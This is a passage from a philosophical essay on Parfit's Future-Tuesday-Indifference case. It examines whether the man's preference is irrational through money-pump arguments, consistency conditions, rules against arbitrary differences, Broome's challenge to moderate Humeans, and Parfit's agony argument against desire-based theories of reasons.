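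The psychiatrist George Ainslie, quoted on the blog *A Curious Miscellany of Items Philosophical, Historical, and Literary* (2010), asked how people who discount so steeply could ever have saved enough food to get through the winter. Strotz had already suggested a partial answer, that people are taught to plan consistently and sometimes find ways to bind themselves, such as taking out insurance policies or joining Christmas savings clubs that pay poor interest. Strotz himself chose to be paid over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used.

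The man in the Switching version also reverses his preference, but in the opposite direction. A hyperbolic discounter typically makes a sensible plan and then gives in to temptation, so binding himself often makes his life better. Parfit's man makes a terrible plan, and changing his mind on Tuesday saves him from it. If he binds himself to the plan, his choices are more stable, but he suffers five times as much pain.

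### Does being exploitable make him irrational?

The man's $2 loss may not show anything about his rationality. Callender points out that only someone who knows when you will change your mind, and what you will pay at each point, can exploit you in this way. Most of us never meet such a person, and we could refuse to trade with anyone who seemed to be one. Parfit also argued that an attitude can be bad for us without being irrational. Grief makes people unhappy, but that doesn't show that they have no reason to grieve. He quoted Hume's answer to someone who says that sorrow is fruitless: "Very true, and for that very reason I am sorry."

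Defenders of money-pump arguments can reply that the lost money is only a symptom of the real fault, a conflict in the person's preferences. This is plausible for someone with cyclic preferences, who at a single moment prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Whichever she has, she would rather have one of the others. Johan Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that rationality requires all four axioms of expected utility theory, though he admits that his argument for continuity is not quite a money pump.

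Philosophers have argued about whether foresight can protect people with cyclic preferences. Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in *Money Pump with Foresight* that they can escape the standard pump by backward induction, which means working out what they would do at the last choice and reasoning back to the first. But he also described a pump with a more persistent exploiter, against whom this reasoning doesn't protect them. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) noted that backward induction has a weakness, because it assumes that a person would still trust her future rationality at a point she could reach only by acting irrationally. They offered a new pump that avoids this problem. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, discussed the objection that people can avoid the threat of exploitation without removing the irrationality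 behind it. He argued that similar objections apply even to a pump that is supposed to work at a single time.

None of this shows that Parfit's man must be exploitable, because he never has cyclic preferences. He has one coherent ranking on Sunday and a different one on Tuesday. If he foresees this change, he can refuse the first trade, so the clinic would have to surprise him to get his money. It could sell him a Tuesday appointment that it falsely claims nobody can cancel, and then sell him a cancellation on Tuesday morning. But a dishonest clinic can also take money from people with ordinary preferences.

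The better objection is that the man works against himself. Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in having a conflict of this kind, as long as you take it into account when you plan. He compared it to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate, and each year the eldest dies. The head of the family may want to set up a trust that his successor can't change. The brothers disagree about how to share the money, but that doesn't make any of them irrational. If the man on Sunday and the man on Tuesday are like two brothers, their conflict might not make either of them irrational.

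People's preferences also change for good reasons. Callender liked coffee ice cream best when he was young and now likes chocolate. He thinks it would be strange to buy a bright orange car just because you wanted one ten years ago. He also cites an experiment in rural Nigeria in which researchers asked people at two different times to choose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. About 43% of the participants chose inconsistently. Callender notes that some had unexpectedly lost income, and it may have been rational for them to change their minds.

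The man in the Switching version doesn't have these excuses. On Sunday he already knows how much each operation will hurt and can predict to the minute when his preference will change, and he learns nothing new by Tuesday. Callender can say that he has always wanted whichever flavour he would enjoy most at the time, so his deeper preference hasn't changed. Parfit's man has no constant preference of this kind, because even when both courses of events are described to him in every detail, he prefers one on Sunday and the other on Tuesday.

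So the charge of inconsistency against the Switching version has some force. Every week the man makes plans that he knows he will want to undo, although nothing will have happened to justify the change. A follower of Hume could reasonably count this as a fault, because it is a conflict among the man's own preferences. But someone who agrees with Strotz will blame him only if he fails to plan for the conflict.

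### The Constant version

In the Constant version, the man gives Tuesday pain a weight of 0 every day, including Tuesday. On Sunday he pays $1 to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, as before. On Tuesday morning he still values the Tuesday operation at 0 and the Wednesday one at −2, so he wouldn't move it back even for free. He has the operation and never regrets paying the dollar. His ranking is stable whether or not the operation hurts less when he doesn't mind it.

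No finite series of trades can exploit him. His ranking never changes, and he only accepts trades that give him something he ranks higher, so he can't end up with something he ranks below what he started with. Gustafsson mentions an objection that certain infinite series can exploit even people who satisfy expected utility theory, but that problem applies to everyone, not just to him.

Strotz's work helps explain the difference between the two versions. He pointed out that someone might give special weight to drinking champagne next September 26 because the day is a certain distance away, or because it is their birthday. A weight that depends on distance may change as the day approaches, but one that depends only on the calendar won't. In the Constant version, the weights depend only on the calendar. In the Switching version, they also depend on whether the day has arrived. Strotz's model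 excluded such mixtures, but his general idea still applies. A person's plans remain consistent if the relative weights of different days don't change. In the Constant version, the man always gives Tuesday a weight of 0 and Wednesday a weight of 1. In the Switching version, he gives them those weights on Sunday, but by Tuesday he gives both days a weight of 1.

Callender separates three conditions that are easy to confuse:

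- Consistency: your preference between two dated outcomes doesn't change as time passes.
- Stationarity: your preference at a given time doesn't change if we move both outcomes later by the same amount.
- Invariance: your preference doesn't change if we move both outcomes and the time at which you compare them by the same amount.

He credits the economist Yoram Halevy with showing that any two of these conditions imply the third.

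| Pattern of concern | Consistency | Stationarity | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbolic discounting | No | No | Yes |
| Switching version | No | No | No |
| Constant version | Yes | No | No |

The man in the Constant version fails stationarity because on Sunday he prefers 10 units of pain on Tuesday to 2 on Wednesday, but doesn't prefer 10 units on Wednesday to 2 on Thursday. He fails invariance because on Sunday he doesn't care about a pain two days away, while on Monday he would. But neither failure makes him change his mind. Callender thinks we have little reason to satisfy stationarity for its own sake, and the best argument he finds for invariance is that mere position in time is an arbitrary basis for a preference. Anyone who criticizes the Constant version for failing invariance is therefore relying on a claim about arbitrariness,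 not on a conflict between the man's preferences.

### Two ways to become consistent

The man in the Switching version could end his conflict by starting to care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would then be an ordinary hedonist and have the operation on Wednesday, with 2 units of pain. But he could also end it by staying indifferent to Tuesday's pain when Tuesday arrives. He would then be the man in the Constant version and have the operation on Tuesday. Both changes would make him equally consistent, so someone who objects only to the conflict has no grounds for recommending the first over the second.

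Suppose that on Sunday a doctor offers the man a choice of two free pills. The first would make him care about all his future Tuesdays, so he would keep his Wednesday appointment, which he now values at −2. The second would make him indifferent to pain on Tuesdays when they come, so he would go through with a Tuesday operation, which he now values at 0. He would take the second pill because he prefers that outcome. Even on a Tuesday, he wouldn't want to take the first pill for the sake of later Tuesdays, because it would lead him to accept pain on other days to avoid pain he doesn't yet care about.

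On Sunday, the man in both versions prefers the worse of two pains. If that preference is irrational, his change of mind on Tuesday can't be the reason, because in the Constant version he never changes his mind.

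## When does an arbitrary distinction make a preference irrational?

If the man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference isn't inconsistent, his fault may be that he distinguishes Tuesdays from other days for no good reason. Parfit said that the man's concern draws an arbitrary line, but he gave no general account of when a line is arbitrary or why arbitrariness is a fault in a basic preference. Other philosophers have tried to give one. In *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, Latham and colleagues (2024) distinguish arbitrariness arguments from "upshot arguments", which are arguments that a preference can make people worse off. The money pump is an upshot argument, and it fails against the Constant version, whereas a rule against arbitrary preferences would apply to both versions.

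### Desires that fit together

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith proposed that we can assess basic desires roughly as we assess beliefs, by how well they fit together. We start with desires not derived from anything more general, and ask whether adding a more general desire would explain and justify them. It counts in favour of adding the new desire if the resulting set would be more coherent and unified, and we may have to give up desires that don't fit. Smith thought that this search for "systematic justification" was by far the most important way in which deliberation creates and destroys basic desires.

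Chappell took up the idea in a blog post, *Coherence and Rational Desires* (2005). He had believed that our ultimate values were beyond rational criticism until he read Smith. Smith imagined someone who thinks three foods taste equally good but wants to eat only two of them. Unless something sets the third food apart, it would make more sense to want all three. In 2007 Chappell applied this reasoning to Parfit's man. He called the indifference ad hoc and argued that a more coherent set of desires would value pleasure on future Tuesdays as much as on any other day. The man wants to avoid pain on each of the other six days of the week. A general desire to avoid pain would explain all six desires, and it would cover Tuesdays too.

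A follower of Hume could accept this and other criticisms of unequal treatment. In 2005 Chappell still denied that a desire could be irrational in itself, except in special cases such as wanting most of one's own desires to be thwarted. He also accepted that a Klansman who cares only about white people's well-being could become coherent by ceasing to care about it, without starting to care about anyone else's.

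Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, asked why a tidier set of desires should be better justified. Suppose someone wants to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. Hubin's question is what mistake he would correct by wanting all three berries and neither citrus fruit instead. Smith's example seems more persuasive than Hubin's because the person in it admits that the third food tastes just as good. We are probably bothered that he is passing up something he would enjoy, not that his desires lack unity. Parfit's man similarly admits that Tuesday's pain will hurt just as much, but this counts against him only if how much a pain hurts determines how much he should care about it.

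Hubin also argued that we can often unify the same desires in several equally good ways, just as many theories can fit the same observations. The man could unify his six desires under a general desire to avoid pain, or under a desire to avoid pain except on future Tuesdays. The first is neater, but the second fits all his attitudes, including his indifference. Smith's method supports the first only if neatness justifies changing what the man cares about.

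Smith himself had not thought that unity was enough. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, explains that people's desires can be general, coherent and unified but still arbitrary, meaning merely idiosyncratic. His book had therefore added a requirement that all possible beings whose desires withstood rational criticism would converge on the same ones. If all such beings would want to avoid agony on every day of the week, we could call the man's indifference arbitrary without first listing the things worth wanting.

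Hubin saw no reason to expect such agreement. If one person wants others to flourish for its own sake and another wants them to suffer for its own sake, both could go on unifying their desires indefinitely and remain opposed. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, likewise argued that Smith had not justified his confidence in convergence.

Smith now agrees that his argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers who study each other's arguments and still end up with different fundamental desires, one utilitarian and the other not. We would already have to know what is desirable to say which of them started from credible premises, and Smith had hoped to learn that from the agreement of ideal reasoners. He still thinks there is rational pressure on some basic desires to be general, coherent and unified. Parfit criticised this idea in *On What Matters* (2011),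 but Smith replies that Parfit showed at best that the pressure doesn't apply to all basic desires.

### Should ends be simple?

A related argument compares ends with theories. Other things being equal, we should accept the simpler of two theories. If a physicist claimed that a law of nature holds on every day except Tuesday, we would want evidence for the exception. Perhaps simplicity is a virtue in ends too. If so, it counts against the man's end, which contains an exception that an ordinary hedonist's end does not.

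However, we usually prefer simple theories because we think they are more likely to be true, and a follower of Hume denies that ends can be true. Joe Carlsmith raises a similar problem about ethics in general. If there is no moral truth for our intuitions to track, it is unclear why we should revise them to form a harmonious system. He observes that even people who reject moral truths often treat their intuitions as imperfect evidence of something.

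Theories have to fit the observations as well as be simple, but it is hard to say what ends have to fit. If the data are the man's present desires, they include his indifference to pain on future Tuesdays, and the simple end of avoiding all pain doesn't fit that. If the data include the badness of agony on every day of the week, his indifference already conflicts with them, and we can criticise him without appealing to simplicity.

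With no data at all, simplicity is too demanding a criterion. It would favour extending the man's concern to Tuesdays, then to other people, and then to other animals. But his ranking would be simpler still if he valued every outcome equally, which would leave him with no preferences.

Simplicity also depends partly on vocabulary. Suppose the man's language has a word, "offpain", for any pain that is not on a future Tuesday. He can then say that he wants to avoid offpain, while an ordinary hedonist who speaks it has to say that he wants to avoid both offpain and pain on future Tuesdays. "Pain" is the better category because it groups together experiences that feel alike, but that reason bases our criticism on how experiences feel, not on the simplicity of the man's end.

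### A rule against arbitrary differences

Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan defended complete temporal neutrality, or equal concern for all parts of one's life, in *Against Time Bias* (2015). They relied partly on the principle that rational preferences are insensitive to arbitrary differences, which Sullivan also defended in her book *Time Biases* (2018). Podgorski calls this principle Nonarbitrariness and uses it to construct an argument against Garfield, who minds pain on Mondays more than on other days. Applied to Parfit's man, the argument is:

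1. At any given time, a rational person's preferences are insensitive to arbitrary differences.
2. The day of the week on which a pain falls is an arbitrary difference.
3. On Sunday, the man's preferences are sensitive to this difference.
4. So the man's preferences on Sunday are irrational.

The second premise only restates Parfit's claim that the date is no reason to prefer a pain, because Sullivan too calls a difference arbitrary if it gives no reason for a preference. *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* similarly refers to preferences that respond to "normatively irrelevant" factors. The first premise turns Parfit's claim into a general rule by requiring a reason for every preference.

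Sullivan described this requirement as an elementary one of "consistency and coherence". If she were right, even a follower of Hume might have to accept it. Podgorski thinks it is a requirement of substantive rationality rather than coherence, because a preference held for no reason can still be coherent.

Podgorski also considers people who are wrong about their reasons. Someone who drinks poison because she reasonably believes it is water is not irrational, so perhaps someone who reasonably believed that dates mattered would not be irrational either. Parfit's man does not have this excuse, because he has no belief that would help to justify his indifference.

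### Whims, tastes, children and voting ages

A woman on a train prefers odd-numbered seats, though she knows that the number gives her no reason to. She also has no reason against her preference, like the shopper choosing between identical tins of soup. The rule implies that she is irrational, which seems harsh. Podgorski cites Lowry and Peterson, who argue that some grounds for a desire are rationally neutral, giving no reason for or against it, and that we may rationally have desires on such grounds. Similarly, an action is morally permissible if there are no moral reasons for or against it.

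Parfit's complaint about preferring the worse pain needs only the weaker rule that a difference which gives no reason must not outweigh something that does. Under this rule, the woman could rationally enjoy her odd-numbered seat, but it would be irrational for her to stand for three hours because only even-numbered seats were free. Someone could rationally use Tuesday to break a tie between two equal pains, but not to choose agony on Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. This rule seems closer to what most people think, but a follower of Hume will still deny that the severity of Tuesday's pain gives the man a reason.

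Tastes are less of a problem for the rule, since liking a flavour more is a reason to choose it. The man might call his indifference a taste, but Chappell, like Parfit, distinguishes disliking an experience from ranking it against another. In the Switching version, the man has ordinary tastes but strange preferences.

Love for one's own child is harder to accommodate. A mother gladly pays for her daughter's piano lessons, but has no wish to pay for an equally musical girl next door. The girls differ only in whose daughters they are, so a rule that we should treat like cases alike seems to imply that her preference is irrational. In *Coherence and Rational Desires*, Chappell accepts part of this conclusion. He uses the same rule to argue that someone who cares only about himself and his friends should care about strangers too. He allows that a close relationship can justify greater concern,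 but he thinks that concern should diminish gradually, without a strict cut-off.

Most people would agree that the mother should care somewhat about the girl next door. But to explain why she may care so much more about her own daughter, we have to say that being someone's parent is a reason for special concern, whereas a pain's being on a Tuesday is no reason to ignore it. We can't learn this from how the two patterns of concern are structured, because the mother singles out a girl, and Parfit's man singles out certain pains, by a feature that isn't part of what the girl or the pains are like.

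A legal cut-off such as a voting age is also arbitrary, but legislators are not irrational to set one, because they have to draw a line somewhere and a clear one is easy to apply. If the voting age is 18, a woman who turns 18 the day after an election can't vote in it, though one more day would hardly improve her judgment. Chappell distinguishes arbitrary policies, which can be sensible means to an end, from arbitrariness in ultimate ends, which he considers necessarily irrational. A sensible legislator would move the line to 18 and a month if that worked better. Parfit's man can't be persuaded to move his line in this way, because he has no purpose that another line would serve better.

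A person could also treat Tuesdays differently as a matter of policy. If she can't avoid some unpleasant appointments each week, she might put them all on Tuesday to keep the other days free. She could just as well have chosen Thursday, but she would still want as little pain as possible on Tuesdays.

All these verdicts depend on what we think can justify a distinction. Podgorski concludes that the people best placed to use the rule think that rationality requires our desires to match what is valuable, and that what is valuable is sufficiently independent of what we desire. A follower of Hume believes neither claim, so she can reject the rule and require only that each person's preferences be consistent with one another.

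### Can consistency stand alone?

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, called someone who holds this position a moderate Humean. An extreme Humean thinks that rationality allows any pattern of preferences. Broome argued that a moderate Humean has to become extreme or give up being a Humean.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument from the example of Maurice. Maurice chooses staying at home over visiting Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. His preferences therefore seem to be intransitive.

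Maurice has an explanation. If he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he would look like a coward, but there is nothing cowardly about turning down Rome. He therefore counts staying at home as two different outcomes. From best to worst, his ranking is:

- staying at home after turning down Rome
- Rome
- mountaineering
- staying at home after turning down mountaineering

This ranking contains no circle. Maurice's redescription seems reasonable, but Broome's argument continues:

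1. If any difference at all can distinguish two outcomes, anyone can escape the charge of inconsistency as Maurice did. Take someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas, and bananas to apples. She can say that an apple she takes instead of an orange is a different outcome from an apple she rejects for a banana. If she does this with all three fruits, her three preferences involve six outcomes, none of which appears twice, so they can't form a circle.
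2. Transitivity then forbids no pattern of preferences among the options that people actually choose between.
3. To give transitivity some content, we need a rational limit on which differences matter. One possible limit is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Another is that we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but must be indifferent between them unless they differ in such a way.
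4. Under either limit, rationality rules out some preferences because of what they are about, even if they are consistent with all the person's other preferences.
5. A moderate Humean can't accept this, so her requirement of consistency is empty.

The argument applies to Parfit's man, who on Sunday prefers 10 units of pain on Tuesday to 2 on Wednesday, and 2 on Wednesday to 10 on Wednesday. These preferences are transitive only if the two pains of 10 units count as different outcomes. If a date can't make it rational to prefer one pain to another, the man is irrational under either of Broome's limits. Under the first, the two pains are the same outcome, so he prefers 10 units to 2 and also 2 units to 10. Under the second, they are different outcomes, but he ought to be indifferent between them and isn't.

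However, Broome's argument shows at most that some differences must be of the wrong kind. It doesn't establish which ones, so it leaves open whether dates are among them. But the Humean could no longer object in principle to the claim that they are.

### Replies to Broome

Mamou discusses a reply by James Dreier, who thought Broome's limits too restrictive. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares which alternative he is turning down. If Maurice hasn't noticed the circle, or has noticed it and doesn't care, his preferences are irrational. To find out whether he cares about the alternative, we can ask him to compare two options: going mountaineering, and staying at home having turned down Rome. He could never face this choice, because if he turned down Rome, mountaineering wasn't the alternative, but he can still have a preference. If he would rather stay at home, this supports his claim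 that he is put off by looking like a coward. On this view, transitivity still forbids circles that no further preference supports.

Mamou objects that Dreier's test gives the wrong result for a woman he calls Mauricette. She makes the same three choices as Maurice, but only because she would be homesick in Rome if she knew she could have stayed at home. She loves skiing, so she would prefer mountaineering to staying at home whichever alternative she had turned down. She therefore fails Dreier's test, though her choices seem no less reasonable than Maurice's. Dreier could test every such comparison, but Mamou thinks it implausible to expect people to work through them all before choosing.

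Mamou replies that decision theory assesses preferences relative to a description of the options, and assumes that the description includes everything the person cares about. If three outcomes capture everything Maurice cares about, he can't also claim to need four, and his preferences are inconsistent. Transitivity therefore constrains preferences once we have the right description, but it doesn't determine which description is right. Mamou wants a separate theory for that, and admits that an argument against Humeans might still succeed when we choose the description.

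Both replies work only if there is some fact about what people care about beyond what they choose. If we inferred everything Maurice cares about from his choices alone, we could explain away any circular preferences, and Broome's problem would return. But there often is such a fact. Maurice would feel ashamed to stay at home, whereas someone whose preferences about fruit were just confused would probably change her mind when a friend pointed it out. A moderate Humean can therefore hope to keep a consistency requirement without saying which things are worth caring about.

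If she does, she has to accept that Parfit's man is consistent on any single day. He isn't muddled, and he cares which day a pain falls on at least as sincerely as Maurice cares about looking like a coward. A complete description of his options must therefore include the day, and under that description his preferences on Sunday are consistent.

### "Tuesdays are what I care about"

The man could make a similar reply to the rule against arbitrary differences, that the day gives him a reason because he cares about it. Podgorski takes this reply seriously. The man needs to claim only that he has a reason to prefer pain on one day of the week to pain on another, not that everyone does, which would be absurd. If people have a reason to prefer whatever would better satisfy their desires, then he has a reason to prefer the Tuesday operation, because it would better satisfy the desires he has on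 Sunday. In that case, his preference is not arbitrary.

Podgorski points out that this follows from some familiar views. Many philosophers think that satisfying a person's desires makes his life go better, and that he has reason to care how well his life goes. They often count a desire only if it meets certain conditions, such as that it is about his own life, that he still has it when it is satisfied, that he wants to have it, or that he would keep it if he were fully informed. Garfield's preference can meet all these conditions, and so can the man's preference in the Constant version. In the Switching version, the man's preference fails one of them, because he no longer prefers Tuesday's agony when it arrives.

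Podgorski suggests that a preference might come to be based on a reason that the preference itself creates, odd as that seems. This might happen in two stages. At first, Garfield arbitrarily prefers pain on Tuesdays to pain on Mondays. This preference makes Tuesday pain in one way better for him, and he may then come to prefer Tuesday pain for that reason. His later preference could be rational even if the original one wasn't.

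But the woman on the train could say the same about odd-numbered seats, and anyone could say it about any other distinction. If caring about a difference makes it non-arbitrary, the rule no longer forbids any basic preference. Someone who thinks that all reasons come from desires may welcome this. To reject the man's answer, one has to hold that the way agony feels gives him a reason to avoid it on Tuesdays, whether or not he cares.

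## Can a theory that bases reasons on desires condemn the preference?

The man's last defence was that he has a reason to prefer Tuesday because he cares which day a pain falls on. This defence assumes that our reasons come from what we want, an idea Parfit later attacked. In *Reasons and Persons* he had allowed that a person's present desires provide reasons unless those desires are irrational, but in *Rationality and Reasons* (2001) he held that desires never provide reasons.

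### Reasons depend on facts, rationality on beliefs

Parfit separated what we have most reason to do from what it is most rational for us to do. Suppose a guest falsely believes that his hotel is on fire. It may be rational for him to jump from the window into the canal, but he has no reason to jump. His false belief would explain the jump but wouldn't count in favour of it. If the canal is frozen, he even has a reason not to jump, though it can't influence him because he hasn't noticed the ice. Reasons in this sense are normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of wanting or doing something whether or not they move anyone.

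Parfit thought that when someone knows the relevant facts, the question of what he has reason to prefer and the question of what he can rationally prefer have the same answer. The man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference knows all of these facts. So if he has a strong reason to prefer the Wednesday operation and no reason to prefer the Tuesday one, his preference is also irrational. Sincerely believing that Tuesday pain is no reason for concern wouldn't make it rational, because on Parfit's account the rationality of a desire depends on a person's non-normative beliefs, such as how much each operation will hurt, and not on his beliefs about reasons.

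### Desire-based and value-based theories

Desire-based theories hold that all practical reasons come from what a person wants, or would want after informed deliberation, as in the Instrumental and Deliberative versions of the Present-aim Theory. Value-based theories hold that reasons come from facts that make things worth wanting or avoiding, such as what agony is like. Many writers, including Parfit in his later work, call these theories "subjective" and "objective" respectively.

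Desire-based and value-based theories usually support the same action, because most of what we want is worth having. Our desires can also change the facts that give us reasons on a value-based theory. If a woman badly wants to win a chess tournament, she will enjoy winning and be upset if she loses, and a defender of a value-based theory can count the enjoyment and distress as her reasons. Parfit used this overlap to explain how so many people could wrongly believe that all reasons come from desires.

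He located the deepest disagreement in our reasons for having desires. If a friend is suffering, you might have four kinds of reason to want her suffering to end:

| Source of the reason | Good in itself | Good because of its effects |
|---|---|---|
| What you want | The end of her suffering would be good in itself | She could enjoy life again |
| Your wanting it | Your sympathy may be good in itself | Your sympathy would comfort her |

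Parfit called reasons in the first row "object-given" and those in the second "state-given". A defender of a desire-based theory cannot accept the top left entry, because on her view every reason to want something must come from a desire. Your desire for the suffering to end can't give you a reason to have that same desire. If a different desire gives you the reason, you have a reason to want the suffering to end only because this would help satisfy the other desire. So you have no reason to want it to end for its own sake.

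The same holds for your own suffering. If reasons depend on desires, the fact that one ordeal would be more painful than another does not by itself give you a reason to prefer the less painful one. Such a theory therefore denies the reason that Parfit accused the man of ignoring.

### The agony argument

Parfit used this point to argue against desire-based theories in *On What Matters* (2011). Sobel replied to a draft of the book in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, where he reports that Parfit gave three arguments against such theories and called only this one decisive.

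Parfit imagined someone who knows that a future event would cause him a period of agony. He can still prevent it, a condition that Wessels, in *Vermeiden von Schmerzen*, spells out before explaining why the argument doesn't convince her. He has deliberated ideally and still has no desire to avoid the agony, nor any other desire that avoiding it would serve. The argument can be set out like this:

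1. Everyone has a reason now to want to avoid, and to try to avoid, his own future agony.
2. On desire-based theories, a person's reasons now depend on what he wants now, or would want now after ideal deliberation.
3. A person could deliberate ideally and still have no present desire that avoiding his future agony would serve.
4. So desire-based theories imply that such a person has no reason to avoid his future agony.
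5. So desire-based theories are false.

One might object that the third premise describes something impossible, because nobody is in agony unless he strongly wants it to stop. Parfit replied that this is true of agony while it lasts, but that a person can know he will hate a future agony without caring about it now.

Critics of desire-based theories had more often objected that everyone has a reason to be moral, even people with no desire to be. Sobel thinks agony makes a better example. Many defenders of these theories are willing to say that a ruthless person may have no reason to behave morally, but it is harder to say that someone has no reason to avoid agony next week.

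The man in the Switching version meets the description in the third premise every Sunday, as far as Tuesdays are concerned. But the agony argument doesn't depend on his unequal treatment of Tuesdays, since it applies just as well to someone who doesn't care about agony on any future day. Parfit's aim was also different, since in 1984 he wanted us to find the man's preference irrational, while in the agony argument he used the corresponding claim about reasons to refute a family of theories.

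A follower of Hume has to reject one of the first three premises, and philosophers have tried each.

### Accepting that the man has no reason

Sharon Street, who defends the man's indifference, rejects the first premise. Her reply relies on what Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, calls "currentism", the view that only my current desires give me non-instrumental reasons. Shemmer imagines a young hiker who jumps from rock to rock along a cliff without a rope. The hiker knows that he may fall and spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair, and says he couldn't care less. If the hiker means it, a currentist has to say that his future suffering gives him no reason to use a rope.

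Shemmer counts Street, Bernard Williams and Mark Schroeder among the currentists, though he admits that many of the people he lists never explicitly discuss the question. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), Schroeder defended a desire-based theory on which, roughly, a reason for you to do something is a fact that helps explain why doing it would promote something you want. If Ronnie wants to dance, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for him to go.

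One might ask what reason Ronnie has to serve his desires, since it seems no desire could explain that reason. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Slaves of the Passions*, Schroeder avoids this difficulty because he takes himself to be saying what a reason is, and so doesn't need a further reason for serving desires.

On this analysis, the man has a reason to book the Tuesday operation, because it would spare him Wednesday pain that he wants to avoid. The agony on Tuesday gives him a reason against booking it only if the agony would interfere with something else he wants. Most people will find both results hard to believe. Schroeder says in *What Matters about Meta-ethics?* that he acknowledges the intuitive force of apparent counterexamples and tries to explain it away. He holds, for instance, that when we say someone has a reason, we usually imply that it is a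 fairly weighty one. So "he has a reason to choose Tuesday" could be true and still sound false, because it suggests that he has a good reason.

This helps with the first result more than the second. "He has no reason to avoid the agony" sounds false even if we add that we mean no reason of any weight. A currentist could explain that reaction by pointing out that almost everyone we have ever met wants to avoid future agony, and that agony would ruin nearly any other plan a person might have. We are therefore right to judge that everyone we know has a reason to avoid it, and we may carry that judgment over to an imaginary man whom Parfit designed to be an exception. But we would expect people to judge this way even if everyone, including the man, had such a reason, so the explanation doesn't show that they are wrong about him.

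Parfit thought that Schroeder's worries about counterexamples showed that he didn't really accept his own view. Schroeder called this "paltry evidence". He argued that philosophers could hardly make progress if they couldn't agree that an example is forceful and then offer competing theories of where its force comes from. This seems right, because someone can find a counterexample forceful without believing that it refutes the theory, just as someone can admit that a stick in water looks bent without believing that it is.

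Yet Schroeder also says that he is more confident that some things matter than in any analysis of mattering, and that conflict with truths we can hardly doubt is a strong argument against an analysis. So by his own standard, it matters whether "everyone has a reason to avoid future agony" is one of those truths. Sobel accepts this claim without argument, although he defends a desire-based theory. Street does not accept it. Schroeder might hope to avoid choosing between the claim and a desire-based theory, because he has argued that such a theory can give everyone strong reasons to be moral, whatever they want. If that argument worked, a similar one might give everyone a reason to avoid agony.

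### Would ideal deliberation remove the indifference?

A second reply, which Parfit anticipated in 1984, is that nobody who had deliberated well would remain indifferent to future agony. If so, the man already has a desire-based reason to avoid agony on a future Tuesday, even though he doesn't currently want to avoid it.

Information alone won't change his mind, because Parfit stipulated that he has no false beliefs and knows how painful each operation will be. Vividly imagining the pain seems more likely to change it. Henry Sidgwick said the usual trouble with future pain is that we foresee it without feeling it in advance. Sobel thinks that giving people an accurate and lasting impression of their future agony would end most actual cases of such indifference. A smoker who doesn't care about lung cancer might care after an hour of feeling what its last stages are like.

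Parfit's man is a harder case than the smoker. When the surgeon proposes a Wednesday, the man imagines the pain well enough to dread it. He has also had painful Tuesdays, on which he minded the pain as much as anyone would. Moving the operation to Tuesday doesn't make the pain any harder for him to picture, so a failure of imagination can't explain why he stops caring.

Sidgwick doubted that vivid foresight would move an agent in every possible case. Sobel concedes this and adds that even if human psychology guaranteed that it would move us, there could be other kinds of agents it would not move, and a theory of reasons should apply to them too.

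A defender could guarantee the result by defining ideal deliberation to include concern for one's future. Parfit objected that a desire-based theorist can't do this, because her theory requires ideal deliberation to be a matter of procedure. You imagine the possible outcomes fully, avoid wishful thinking, assess probabilities correctly, and so on. Parfit agreed with the political philosopher John Rawls that if we know only that people are rational, we don't know what ends they will pursue, only that they will pursue them intelligently. If every ideal deliberator had to end up caring about agony, we would know one of their ends in advance.

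Michael Smith's proposal that deliberation makes our desires more coherent and unified looks like a way round this, since coherence sounds like a matter of procedure. Parfit's answer in *On What Matters* was that we can't call the man's preference arbitrary, and the ordinary preference for less pain not arbitrary, without making two claims:

- If an ordeal would be on a future Tuesday, this gives us no reason to care about it less.
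- If an ordeal would be less painful, this does give us a reason to care about it less.

Both are claims about object-given reasons, and Parfit held that defenders of desire-based theories can't appeal to such claims because they deny that we have such reasons. But they should still be able to accept the first claim, since they think that no fact about an ordeal by itself gives anyone a reason to care about it less, and its date is one such fact. They have difficulty only with the second claim, because without it they would have to say that wanting less pain is just as arbitrary as wanting pain on Tuesdays.

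### The desire he will have on Tuesday

Sobel's own reply relies on a desire that the man in the Switching version is certain to have. Once the surgeon starts on Tuesday, the man will desperately want the pain to stop, so he will then have a desire-based reason to avoid it. If that reason also counts on Sunday, he has a reason not to book the operation, whatever he cares about that day.

Thomas Nagel had already argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that reasons carry over from one time to another in a person's life. He asked whether a person can accept a principle of action while thinking of himself as someone who exists over time, or only by setting that idea aside. A man who says on Sunday that Tuesday's reasons don't matter to him seems to treat Tuesday as if it were not part of his life.

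Sobel's version, which he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle, is that if a person will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help himself get it then. For example, if you will have a reason to drink water on tomorrow's walk, you have a reason to fill a bottle tonight, even if you aren't thirsty now and don't yet care whether you will be.

Parfit didn't consider theories with such a principle to be subjective. He mentioned a "temporally neutral desire-based theory" only to say that it was very different from the theories he was discussing. Sobel gives several reasons for thinking that the principle fits a desire-based theory well:

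- It doesn't tell anyone what to care about. It gives no guidance until a person has started, or will start, to care about one thing rather than another.
- Defenders of desire-based theories already accept that we have reasons to take the means to our ends, whether or not we care about being efficient. The transfer principle likewise tells us how to serve our concerns, wherever in our lives they fall.
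- One might complain that it restricts the desires a deliberator may end up with. So does the requirement that preferences be transitive, which nobody regards as incompatible with a desire-based theory.

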